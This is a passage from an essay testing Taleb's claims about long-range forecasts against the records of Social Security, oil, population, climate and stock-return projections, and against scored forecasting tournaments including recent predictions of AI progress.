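Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared the official forecasts with the outcomes. Until about 2000, the errors in the financial forecasts were split roughly evenly between too optimistic and too pessimistic. After that, nearly all of them made the system look healthier than it was.

Kashin and colleagues' most damaging evidence concerns life expectancy, which rises so smoothly that it ought to be easy to forecast. Every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated male life expectancy in 2010. The 2005 report, looking only five years ahead, projected that a man of 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, but the actual figure was 17.9. Only one of the 29 published ranges for that figure contained the true value. The actuaries built these forecasts from about 200 separate judgments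 about how fast death rates would fall. Kashin and colleagues say the actuaries seem to have disregarded advisers who told them to assume faster gains.

These errors support Taleb's claims about forecasters and stated uncertainty far better than his claim about quantities. The quantity was predictable, but the experts predicted it badly and published ranges that were too narrow. The effect on the budget was modest at first, though the error was growing steadily. Kashin and colleagues estimate that there were about 151,000 more male pensioners in 2010 than the 2005 report projected. At roughly $14,000 each, they cost about $2 billion, or 0.3% of that year's $712.5 billion in spending.

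Birth projections went wrong even faster. The 2010 report overestimated that year's births by 8%, partly because its latest birth figures were from 2006. But forecasts of legal immigration that year were within 1% of the actual number, because Congress largely sets it.

The bias in death rates did not last. The Social Security Administration lists higher-than-expected death rates among the main reasons the balance improved in the 2019 report. But birth rates have kept falling. In 2026 the trustees cut their long-run assumption from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75, and the 75-year deficit widened from 3.82 to 4.42 points. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) attributes 0.35 points of the change to lower birth rates, which is more than any year's demographic revisions between 1984 and 2023.

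The projected run-out date stayed at 2034 because a child born today will not pay the tax until the 2040s. The trustees estimate that fertility of 1.75 instead of 2.15 changes the average cost over 25 years by only 0.03 percentage points, but raises the 75-year average by almost a full point. So the number of pensioners can be projected fairly safely for a few decades, but the number of workers for only about twenty years.

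### Oil

The US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, projects fuel prices and quantities decades ahead and reviews its own record. An edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* from about 2006 gives two sets of average errors. In one, projections were off by 52.9% for the world oil price and 2.9% for American petroleum consumption. In the other, they were off by 20.8% and 1.8%. In both sets, the average percentage error for price was more than ten times that for consumption. These averages combine short and long horizons, so they do not show how fast errors grew with the length of the projection.

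The agency's figures also match Taleb's story about the official whose department raised its forecast from $27 to $54. Its outlook for 2004 put the 2025 price at $27 a barrel in 2002 dollars, and its outlook for 2006 put it at about $54 in 2004 dollars. If these are the forecasts Taleb heard about, the change took two years instead of six months.

In 2025 crude oil sold for roughly $65 to $70, or about $37 in 2002 dollars and $39 in 2004 dollars. The first forecast was more than a quarter too low and the second more than a third too high. Those errors are respectable for forecasts made twenty years ahead, but they depend heavily on the year chosen. In 2012 oil cost more than three times what the 2004 outlook had projected for that year. The $27 forecast was also close to the price when it was made, so it was little better than a prediction of no change.

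Other methods do not clearly improve on that benchmark. Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson (2013), in *Forecasting the Price of Oil*, found that oil futures prices did not reliably beat it, even over a year or so. The EIA now takes its oil price paths from outside its model and publishes high and low versions alongside the main one, which partly addresses Taleb's complaint about missing ranges.

An invention can ruin a projection, as happened with U.S. oil production. From the early 2010s, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing (pumping fluid into rock to crack it) made previously unprofitable shale deposits worth exploiting. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that American output rose much faster than the agency had projected, and that even the scenarios with more oil and faster technical progress were too low. The agency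 had also expected the country to remain a net importer of petroleum, but it became a net exporter. This resembles Taleb's example of the planner who could not describe the wheel, although engineers already had the main techniques in 2007. Nobody knew how cheap those techniques would become.

Even consumption, the steady quantity in the older review, became harder to predict. Total American energy use had grown for decades, and the agency projected that it would keep growing. It stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, so the error grew with every further year of the projection. The agency attributes this to slower economic growth, the pandemic, a shift to less energy-intensive business, and efficiency laws that its main projection could not include because it assumes that laws do not change.

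### Hotelling's rule

If oil prices had a reliable drift, the best candidate for its cause would be Hotelling's rule, under which the price minus the cost of extraction rises at the rate of interest. If p is today's price, c the cost of extraction and r the interest rate, the price after t years should be

c + (p − c)(1 + r)^t

If the price is $60, the cost is $20 and interest is 3% above inflation, the $40 margin grows to $97 in thirty years, and the price reaches $117.

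Prices have not followed this rule over the long run. A price growing at 3% a year would have risen nearly fortyfold between 1890 and 2013, but the coal price in Farmer and Lafond's data ended about where it began. After the shocks of the 1970s, many forecasters expected oil prices to keep rising, much as the rule suggests, but the price collapsed in 1986.

Economists can defend Hotelling's rule by pointing out that it applies only to the margin of price over cost, which outsiders rarely observe. If new deposits keep turning up, the resource is not very scarce and the margin may be small. If drilling gets cheaper, the price can fall while the margin rises. *Hotelling under Pressure* (Anderson, Kellogg and Salant, 2018) found that producers in Texas hardly changed the output of existing wells when prices moved, because underground pressure limits the flow. They changed how many new wells they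 drilled instead, and the paper argues that Hotelling's reasoning works better for that decision.

These defences may save the rule as economic theory, but they make it useless for a thirty-year projection. A forecaster would need to know future discoveries and drilling costs, which are the hardest things to foresee. Taleb's argument is well supported in the case of oil prices.

### Population

The United Nations has projected world population since the 1950s, and its record is one of the best for any social quantity. In the late 1950s it projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000. The actual figure was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion, an error of about 2% after more than forty years. The 1968 projection for 2000 was less accurate, at about 6.5 billion, even though it was made ten years later.

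A sceptic can answer that this forecast took little skill. World population was growing by about 1.8% a year in the 1950s, and extending that rate from 1957 would also have given about 6.2 billion. Extending the 1950s rate would fail badly today, because growth has since fallen below 1%. The UN's method allows for such changes by following each age group through births and deaths.

Errors for individual countries can also cancel out in the world total. The US National Research Council (2000), in *Beyond Six Billion*, examined past projections for individual countries and found an average error of about 5% at five years and 17% at thirty. Much of the short-range error came from inaccurate estimates of a country's starting population. Taleb's joke about next summer is fair for countries with poor records, where the government may not know even the current population.

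Births cause the largest surprises. American birth rates fell so low in the 1930s that demographers expected the population to stop growing. In 1947 the demographer Pascal Whelpton and his colleagues, working with the US Census Bureau, gave a middle projection in which the population peaked at about 165 million around 1990. The actual population passed 165 million in 1955. The baby boom had already begun when they published, but they took it for a brief postwar catch-up. The error lasted for decades, as a permanent shock does, because the children of the boom had children of their own.

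Recent surprises have gone the other way, with fertility and population falling below UN projections. The UN's 2012 projections had South Korea's fertility rising slowly from about 1.3 children per woman, but it fell to 0.72 in 2023. In 2019 the UN expected China's population to peak in 2031, but it began to shrink in 2022. That was a large error in timing for a three-year horizon, although the projected total for 2022 was only about 2% too high. Between 2019 and 2024 the UN also lowered its projection of world population in 2100 from 10.9 billion to 10.2 billion. It is too early to know whether the new figure is too high or too low.

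The number of adults in a country twenty years from now is one of the safest long-range forecasts, barring catastrophe or mass migration. The number of children is harder to forecast, and it determines more of the total population as the horizon lengthens.

### Climate

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 against the warming measured after each was published. Ten were consistent with the observations.

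A projection can go wrong because the climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less than assumed. To separate the two, the researchers also compared projected and observed warming per unit of added heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. On that measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example of wrong emissions assumptions is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988, which had about 50% too much warming. Most of the excess came from assuming more methane and more chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that governments agreed to limit in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, than there turned out to be. Policy was harder to forecast than the physics, and it was also the harder part of the Social Security projections.

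The early projections deserve particular credit because global temperature had been flat or slightly falling from the 1940s to the early 1970s. Forecasting either no change or a continuation of the trend would have missed the warming that followed. The record is still small, because many of the models share ideas and all are tested against the same planet's climate.

Since then, temperatures have been harder to predict from one year to the next than over decades. In early 2023 forecasters expected a warm year, but it was about 0.2°C warmer than statistical forecasts had suggested, a gap as large as a decade of warming. In 2024 the world was about 1.55°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and 2025 was slightly cooler. These years lie in the upper part of the range that climate models had projected, and scientists disagree about whether warming has sped up. If it has, some projections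 that looked right in 2020 will prove too low. But an error of 0.2°C, though large in a forecast for next year, is small in a forecast of more than a degree of warming over half a century.

### Ten-year stock returns

The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller argued that even stock market returns are easier to predict over ten years than over one. In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (1998), they compared American share prices with companies' average earnings over the previous ten years. When prices were high relative to earnings, returns over the next ten years tended to be poor. The ratio explained only a few percent of the variation in one-year returns, but about a third of the variation in ten-year returns.

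Market valuations behave like other quantities that tend to return to a normal level. An expensive market can easily get more expensive next year, but it is less likely to stay expensive for a decade.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2008), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, objected that the rise from one year to ten is what chance would produce as well. Valuations change slowly, so a market that is expensive this year will probably be expensive next year too. A regression over ten years therefore uses nearly the same information as a regression over one year, ten times over. Suppose that 95% of the gap between the current valuation and the normal one survives each year, and let b be the effect of the gap on next year's return. The effect over ten years is

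b(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) ≈ 8b

The effect of valuation on returns is 8 times as large over ten years as over one, but the random variation is only about √10, or 3.2, times as large. The share of variation that valuation explains is therefore about 8²/10, or 6.4, times as large. If it explains 5% at one year, it explains about 32% at ten.

This multiplication happens whether b is a real effect or an accident of the sample. Boudoukh and his colleagues calculated that, if returns are unpredictable, the one-year and five-year estimates will still have a correlation of 94%. The large ten-year figure therefore adds little evidence to the weak one-year figure. The data are also limited, since the period from 1871 to 1997 contains only twelve separate decades.

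The objection does not rule out long-range predictability. If b is real, ten-year returns are more predictable than one-year returns, just as a drift shows more clearly over time. So the dispute is over whether a small one-year effect exists. The economist John Cochrane argued in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2008) that it does. High prices relative to dividends must lead either to faster dividend growth or to lower returns, and dividends do not grow faster afterwards. Welch and Goyal, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), tested valuation ratios and other popular predictors as an investor would have used them at the time, and found that they generally forecast returns no better than the average past return did.

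Campbell and Shiller's method, applied to data up to January 1997, implied that share prices would fall by roughly 40% after inflation over the next ten years. Instead, they were almost 50% higher in January 2007, though by March 2009, after the financial crisis, they were about a quarter below their 1997 level. Shares also looked expensive by this measure in early 2014, and over the next ten years they returned about 9% a year after inflation. Anyone who sold because of the ratio would have missed large gains by selling too early, and there are too few independent decades of data to tell whether the ratio is wrong or merely a weak predictor.

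The table sets these records against the claim about quantities.

| Quantity | Record at short range | Record over decades | Does it bear out Taleb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security's cost | About 1% off at one year | About 13% off at 25 years | No |
| Social Security's reserves | About 2.5% off at one year | About 40% off at 15 to 25 years | Only at long range |
| Oil price | Hard to beat "no change" | Off by a factor of three in some years | Yes |
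| American oil production | About 5% off before the shale boom | Far too low after it | Mostly |
| World population | Small errors | About 2% to 6% off at 30 to 40 years | No |
| Population of single countries | About 5% off at five years | About 17% off at thirty | Partly |
| Global temperature | About 0.2°C off in 2023 | Most projections consistent with the outcome | No |
| Stock returns | Almost unpredictable | Possibly more predictable over ten years | Disputed |

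## What scored forecasts show about distance and skill

Most predictions about politics, war and technology come from individuals answering one question at a time, not from agencies with decades of published projections, and few of the long-range predictions have reached their target dates. The scored forecasts mostly looked ahead five years or less. They show roughly how fast accuracy falls over that period, and they help test the assumption behind Taleb's claim, that a person's short-range record shows how much to trust their forecasts decades ahead.

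### Expert Political Judgment

People who say that experts cannot forecast usually cite *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book in which Tetlock reported his scores for 284 experts. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely each seemed. For example, they might judge whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. Most of the questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

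Tetlock then compared the experts with several alternatives. Statistical models beat everyone easily. Always predicting "more of the same" worked slightly better than the average expert, who did slightly better than a forecaster who gives all three outcomes an equal chance (Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimpanzee"). Berkeley undergraduates, representing people without expertise, did far worse than the experts.

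The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that comparing the experts with a chimpanzee choosing at random treats them harshly. The questions were hard, and all three possible answers were reasonable, so the chimpanzee could never make a foolish prediction such as growth of a million percent. The experts would have looked better if some questions had been easy. Collins accepts this but thinks the fairer comparison is with a forecast of "more of the same", which beat the experts.

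Knowing a subject well made little difference to accuracy. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and experts did this more than amateurs. An expert can think of more ways for a government to fall, which may make its fall seem likelier than it is.

Tetlock and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, for specialists and non-specialists alike. How fast it fell depended on the region, the moment in history and the type of outcome. But the book's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, and its "short-term" ones looked one or two, because hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due. Citing the book against a thirty-year projection therefore means extrapolating from a comparison between next year and about four years from now.

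Style of thinking was the best predictor of an expert's accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) divides the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything and often call things certain or impossible, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and often say "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and sometimes beat a forecast of "more of the same", though not by much. Foxes were also quicker to learn from surprises. By Collins's account, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

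Some hedgehogs defended themselves with a version of the slow-trends reply. They said Tetlock's horizons were too short, because the world's long-run direction is clear even though single events are hard to predict. Collins points out that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so only a few of them could have been right about that direction. One of them may have been, but nobody could have told which one from five years of scores.

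Planners often think about the distant future by writing scenarios, and Tetlock tested this method. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again with the possible outcomes split into many detailed storylines. The probabilities should have added up to 100% both times, but those for the storylines totaled 158% on average, and 209% among the foxes, who found too many of the stories plausible. When Tetlock had them scale their figures back to 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

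### The American intelligence tournament

The forecasting tournament that began in 2011, which Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won, gives a closer view of forecasts up to a year ahead. The intelligence research agency behind it hoped the best team would beat the simple average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the tournament's first year and by 50% in its fourth. Tetlock said in his 2015 class that his team passed the fourth-year target in the first year. He credited the choice of forecasters, their work in teams, about an hour of training, and a formula that moved the crowd's average closer to 0% or 100%. The formula works because people who each know something different tend to be too cautious individually. If five people each have a different reason to think an event 70% likely, their reasons together justify a higher figure.

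The superforecasters could also predict further ahead. Tetlock said they forecast about as well 400 days before the outcome as ordinary participants did about 80 days before. Open Philanthropy describes similar results from one of the project's unpublished reports. In that report, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance 375 days ahead, while superforecasters did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

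Most forecasts in the tournament looked only one to six months ahead, so they are weak evidence about decades. Muehlhauser cautiously suggested that the superforecasters' accuracy might keep falling fairly slowly at longer horizons. A commenter on his essay objected that the rate of decline depends on which questions the organizers ask. Forecasts of a coin toss would be equally useless however far ahead they were made. Forecasts of whether a minister will still be in office on 31 December improve through the year mainly because less time remains for anything to go wrong. The rate of decline therefore reflects how quickly news arrives about one kind of question, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for a pension system or an oil field.

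### Forecasts on PredictionBook and Metaculus

PredictionBook and Metaculus are websites where hobbyists post forecasts and later see how they did. The research group Rethink Priorities collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook and sorted them by the time between forecast and outcome. The table's last column gives the Brier score to expect if the forecasters' stated probabilities were exactly right.

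| Time until the outcome | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts made six years ahead can score better than forecasts made six months ahead, because many of the questions people ask about the distant future are easier. Suppose a site has only two questions, and lower scores are better. One is about a close election, and forecasts of it score 0.25 six months ahead and 0.20 one month ahead. The other asks whether a stable monarchy will become a republic, and forecasts of it score 0.04 six years ahead and 0.01 six months ahead. Forecasts on both questions improved as the date approached, yet the three made within a year of the outcome average 0.15, which is worse than the 0.04 for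 the one made six years ahead.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Rethink Priorities considers it a very plausible explanation of the table. An earlier analysis of the two sites had found the same pattern, and evidence that forecasts on any one question improved as its date came closer. To measure how accuracy falls with distance, a researcher therefore has to compare early and late forecasts of the same question.

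Even a question with fixed wording can get easier as the horizon grows. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a ruler has a 10% chance of leaving office in any one year. Asked whether the ruler will be gone within a year, the forecaster will say 10% and can expect a Brier score of 0.09. Over five years the right answer is 41% and the expected score is 0.24, almost as bad as a coin toss. Over 25 years, with exactly the same knowledge, the right answer is 93% and the expected score is 0.07.

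The expected scores in the table support this explanation. The actual score is worse than the expected one by 0.022 to 0.024 at every horizon. Forecasters therefore misjudged the probabilities about as much at five years as at one, and nearly all of the improvement came from their giving more extreme answers to distant questions, usually that something would not happen.

On Metaculus, by contrast, forecasts were slightly less accurate at longer horizons. Rethink Priorities examined the site's combined forecasts on 798 yes-or-no questions and found an average Brier score of 0.151 when the outcome was less than a year away and about 0.17 at longer horizons. This comparison has the same flaw, because the mix of questions on Metaculus also changes with distance.

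On both sites, the events people forecast happened less often than they expected, and the gap was larger at longer horizons. Users mostly ask whether something interesting will happen, and usually it doesn't. Rethink Priorities calculated that a 70% forecast on PredictionBook should have been about 64% if the outcome was less than a year away, and about 49% if it was more than five years away. These corrections are rough, and Rethink Priorities advises against relying on them, but they match Tetlock's finding that people give change too high a probability.

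### Why few old forecasts can be scored

Scored forecasts rarely reach beyond five years, so one alternative is to find old long-range forecasts and grade them now. Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 and concluded that he could learn little from them.

Some old forecasts are precise enough to score. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was just under 370. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 0.2 billion too high. Many other old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

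Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but there is no agreed definition of where a city ends, and the available sources had no figure for 2000 itself. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure and a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. In most cases there is also no benchmark for comparison, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecaster chose easy subjects.

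Muehlhauser also found that hardly anyone had planned to check the forecasts. The people who ran or paid for even the best-known long-range studies seem never to have scored them, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Gardner and Tetlock give an example of this indifference from the Second World War. Kenneth Arrow, a young statistician who later won a Nobel Prize, discovered that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors replied that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

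Long-range forecasters who give no probability or range run no risk of being shown wrong, which supports Taleb's complaint about stated uncertainty. The omission doesn't show that their forecasts were bad, because nobody knows how accurate they were.

### Futurists

Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded predictions that were specific and old enough to judge. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing only the failures.

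| Futurist | Share of gradable predictions that came true |
|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | 3% |
| Alvin Toffler, John Naisbitt | Mostly too vague to score |
| Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller | Very low, from few predictions |

These percentages depend heavily on who does the grading. Kurzweil, an American inventor, has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu graded the predictions that a supporter had cited for this claim and found 7% of them correct. Even 7% would show some skill if only one in a hundred predictions that bold normally came true. But the futurists did not present their predictions as unlikely to come true.

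Luu looked at how the predictions failed and found that most of the futurists relied on some trend growing exponentially and rounded the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and predicted that within ten years the gain would exceed one year per year, so that a person's remaining life would never run out. The actual gain was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil also extrapolated the growth in computer performance without considering what was producing it, and expected it to speed up when chip engineers widely expected it to slow down.

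Luu then looked for people with better records, but he picked them from memory, so the sample is biased. Caplan got 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50% on subjects he knew in depth from working at Amazon and Google. Caplan doubted dramatic change and Yegge knew how particular technologies worked, while the futurists did neither.

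### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute set out to learn whether people who predict the near future more accurately also have more reliable views of the distant future. From June to October it brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). They answered 172 questions about periods ranging from the next couple of years to the end of the century, and tried to persuade one another.

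The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the end of the century. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, and the typical superforecaster put it at about 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not change either group's mind much. Nobody can settle such a dispute by waiting for the outcome, so a way to judge the forecasters themselves would be especially valuable.

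The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who did about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and it showed weak signs of beating "no change" but not "the trend continues".

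This ranking looks similar to the one Tetlock found in 2005. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. On such questions a simple rule is nearly perfect, so even the most knowledgeable person has little room to do better.

The researchers then divided the participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their views of the risks by 2100. They found no pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero. These scores are therefore no help in deciding whether to believe the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters.

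The researchers found that accurate forecasters disagree about 2100 as much as inaccurate ones do. This doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range skill, because the outcomes are 75 years away and the researchers could only compare forecasters' short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100. The forecasters closest to the truth may or may not be the ones with the best scores so far.

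Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rank people reliably. Suppose one forecaster's true average Brier score is 0.16 and another's is 0.18, and the gap between their scores on a single question typically varies by 0.2. After 38 questions, the average gap is uncertain by 0.2/√38, or about 0.03, which is more than the real difference of 0.02. For the difference to be twice the typical error, they would need about 400 independent questions. Scores this noisy could easily obscure a real link between skill and belief. A forecaster could answer 400 ten-year questions in a few weeks, but the questions would not be independent, because a single pandemic or financial crisis would affect many of them.

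### Forecasts about AI

The tournament's largest surprise was how fast AI progressed. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. On three other tests of AI systems, both groups also gave the actual results low probabilities, and the superforecasters' were lower each time.

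On each of the four questions, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Together, the four results favour the experts by much closer to a single one of these ratios, between two and four to one, than to the product of all four, about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved.

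The pattern reversed for climate technology, where forecasters expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on the first and less accurate on the second.

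Later forecasts about AI were mostly too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

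AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics may have been further off than anyone else's. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds up, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late.

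Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey that asked respondents at the end of 2024 about results one year later. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on two other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of computer hacking. The Planned Obsolescence blogger took the same survey and somewhat overestimated the test results but greatly underestimated revenue. By Todd's account, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. It would therefore be too strong to claim that forecasters cannot foresee AI, although their errors were usually in the same direction.

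Todd attributes his errors to how he handled a speed-up in progress in 2024. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. Base rates support this approach, since most sudden accelerations fade, and the futurists in Luu's review went wrong by assuming they would last. The approach made Todd's forecasts less accurate in this case, but one case cannot show whether it is a bad approach in general.

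The Brier score makes the trade-off clear. Suppose one forecaster gives every unusually fast trend a 10% chance of keeping its pace, and another always says 50%. The second will always score 0.25. If a share x of the trends keep their pace, the first can expect

0.81x + 0.01(1 − x)

which is below 0.25 as long as x is less than 30%. The doubter can therefore be badly wrong about AI and still be the better forecaster of trends in general, provided that fewer than three in ten fast trends last. Neither the tournament nor Todd's review has enough separate trends to estimate that share.

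A forecaster's response to a first miss is easier to judge. Todd had changed his approach by the end of 2025, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. Kurzweil has kept the same method through decades of failed predictions, and the date at which he expects people to gain a year of life each year has moved more than a year later for every year that passes. Someone who, in late 2026, still gave AI a small chance of keeping its pace after its progress had repeatedly exceeded forecasts would have a much weaker excuse than the superforecasters of 2022.

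### How much a short record proves

Taleb's claim about forecasters has some direct support. According to CXO Advisory's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their own field. Long-term in the book mostly means three to five years, so a one-year record is a fair guide to who will forecast well about five years ahead.

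At longer range, the link between short-range and long-range skill might weaken or disappear, but even a weak link would be useful. Suppose the correlation between a person's short-range skill and their skill at 25 years is 0.3. This is only an assumption, because nobody has measured the correlation at that distance. A forecaster who is two standard deviations above average at short range, roughly the top 2%, can then expect to be 0.6 standard deviations above average at 25 years, or better than about 73% of people. Likewise, a forecaster in the bottom 2% can expect to do worse than about 73% of people. That is a good reason to give such a person's forecast less weight, but not nearly enough reason to ignore it.

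Taleb's argument is weakest when forecasters' short-term failure is that they can't beat a simple rule. Over one or two years, "no change" and "the trend continues" are so accurate for slow or rare events that failing to beat them shows little about what a forecaster knows. The clearest example is Tetlock's nuclear experts, who only matched "no change" at five years but beat it easily at 25.

Overconfidence shows up even in a short record, because events that an overconfident person calls 90% likely happen much less than 90% of the time. On PredictionBook, people who had made only one forecast were far more overconfident than those who had made over a hundred. But even the heavy users expected too many things to happen when the outcome was more than a year away, so practice at short range did not eliminate the error at long range. A forecaster who overstates the chance of change at one year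 will probably overstate it by more at ten, so readers can reasonably discount that person's confident long-range predictions much more heavily than those of someone who has merely failed to beat a forecast of "no change".

The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. With the 2030 results, the researchers can check whether the people who did best over three years also did best over eight.

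## Yes-or-no forecasts and the size of what happens

A Brier score counts every event that happens as a 1, whatever its size. In 1997 Tetlock asked people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. A single bomb that killed 100,000 people and a war that killed 600 million would both have counted as "yes". Taleb thinks this makes a good record on such questions nearly worthless as a guide to serious risks. He and Tetlock argued about it from 2013 to 2023, and the argument affects how much weight to give a good score on 25-year forecasts.

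### The agreement of 2013

In their joint paper, Taleb and Tetlock called yes-or-no predictions "binaries" and predictions whose outcome can take many values "vanilla", the traders' word for ordinary option contracts. They wrote that most real exposures (what people stand to gain or lose) are vanilla, and that using yes-or-no bets to protect against them can be disastrous. Their example, in a passage reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers saw that the great European powers might go to war, but almost nobody saw that the war would kill 20 million people. An observer who put the chance of war at 80% would have earned a very good Brier score of 0.04 without foreseeing its scale.

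The outcome to prepare for can also be the opposite of the most likely one. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, retells a story about a trader who assures his manager that the market will go up, but turns out to have bet on a fall. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the market rises by 1% and a 20% chance that it drops by 10%. The trader is right to expect a rise, but shareholders will lose 1.2% on average.

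Morgan Stanley made the opposite mistake before the financial crisis. According to Taleb's *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, the bank correctly predicted trouble in the American mortgage market but set up its position to profit from a modest decline. The decline was much deeper, and the bank lost billions.

That undated working paper reuses text from the joint paper, including a concession to Tetlock that people can learn to make good yes-or-no predictions, at least over short periods and with quick feedback. Taleb adds that getting better at them may leave people "oblivious to catastrophic vanilla exposure". So the two men disagreed about what superforecasters' skill is good for, not about whether they have it.

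### The Pareto distribution

The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found that about a fifth of Italians owned four-fifths of the land. If the smallest possible event has size 1, the chance that an event is larger than x is

x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and the smaller it is, the fatter the tail. Events that pass a threshold K overshoot it by K/(α − 1) on average, so their average size is

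K × α/(α − 1)

This works only if α is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite.

Consider two such distributions that differ only in the exponent, with a threshold of 100.

| | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.1 | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an event exceeds 100 | 0.1% | 0.63% | 6 |
| Average size of the events that do | 300 | 1,100 | 4 |
| Expected loss from them (chance × average size) | 0.3 | 6.9 | 23 |

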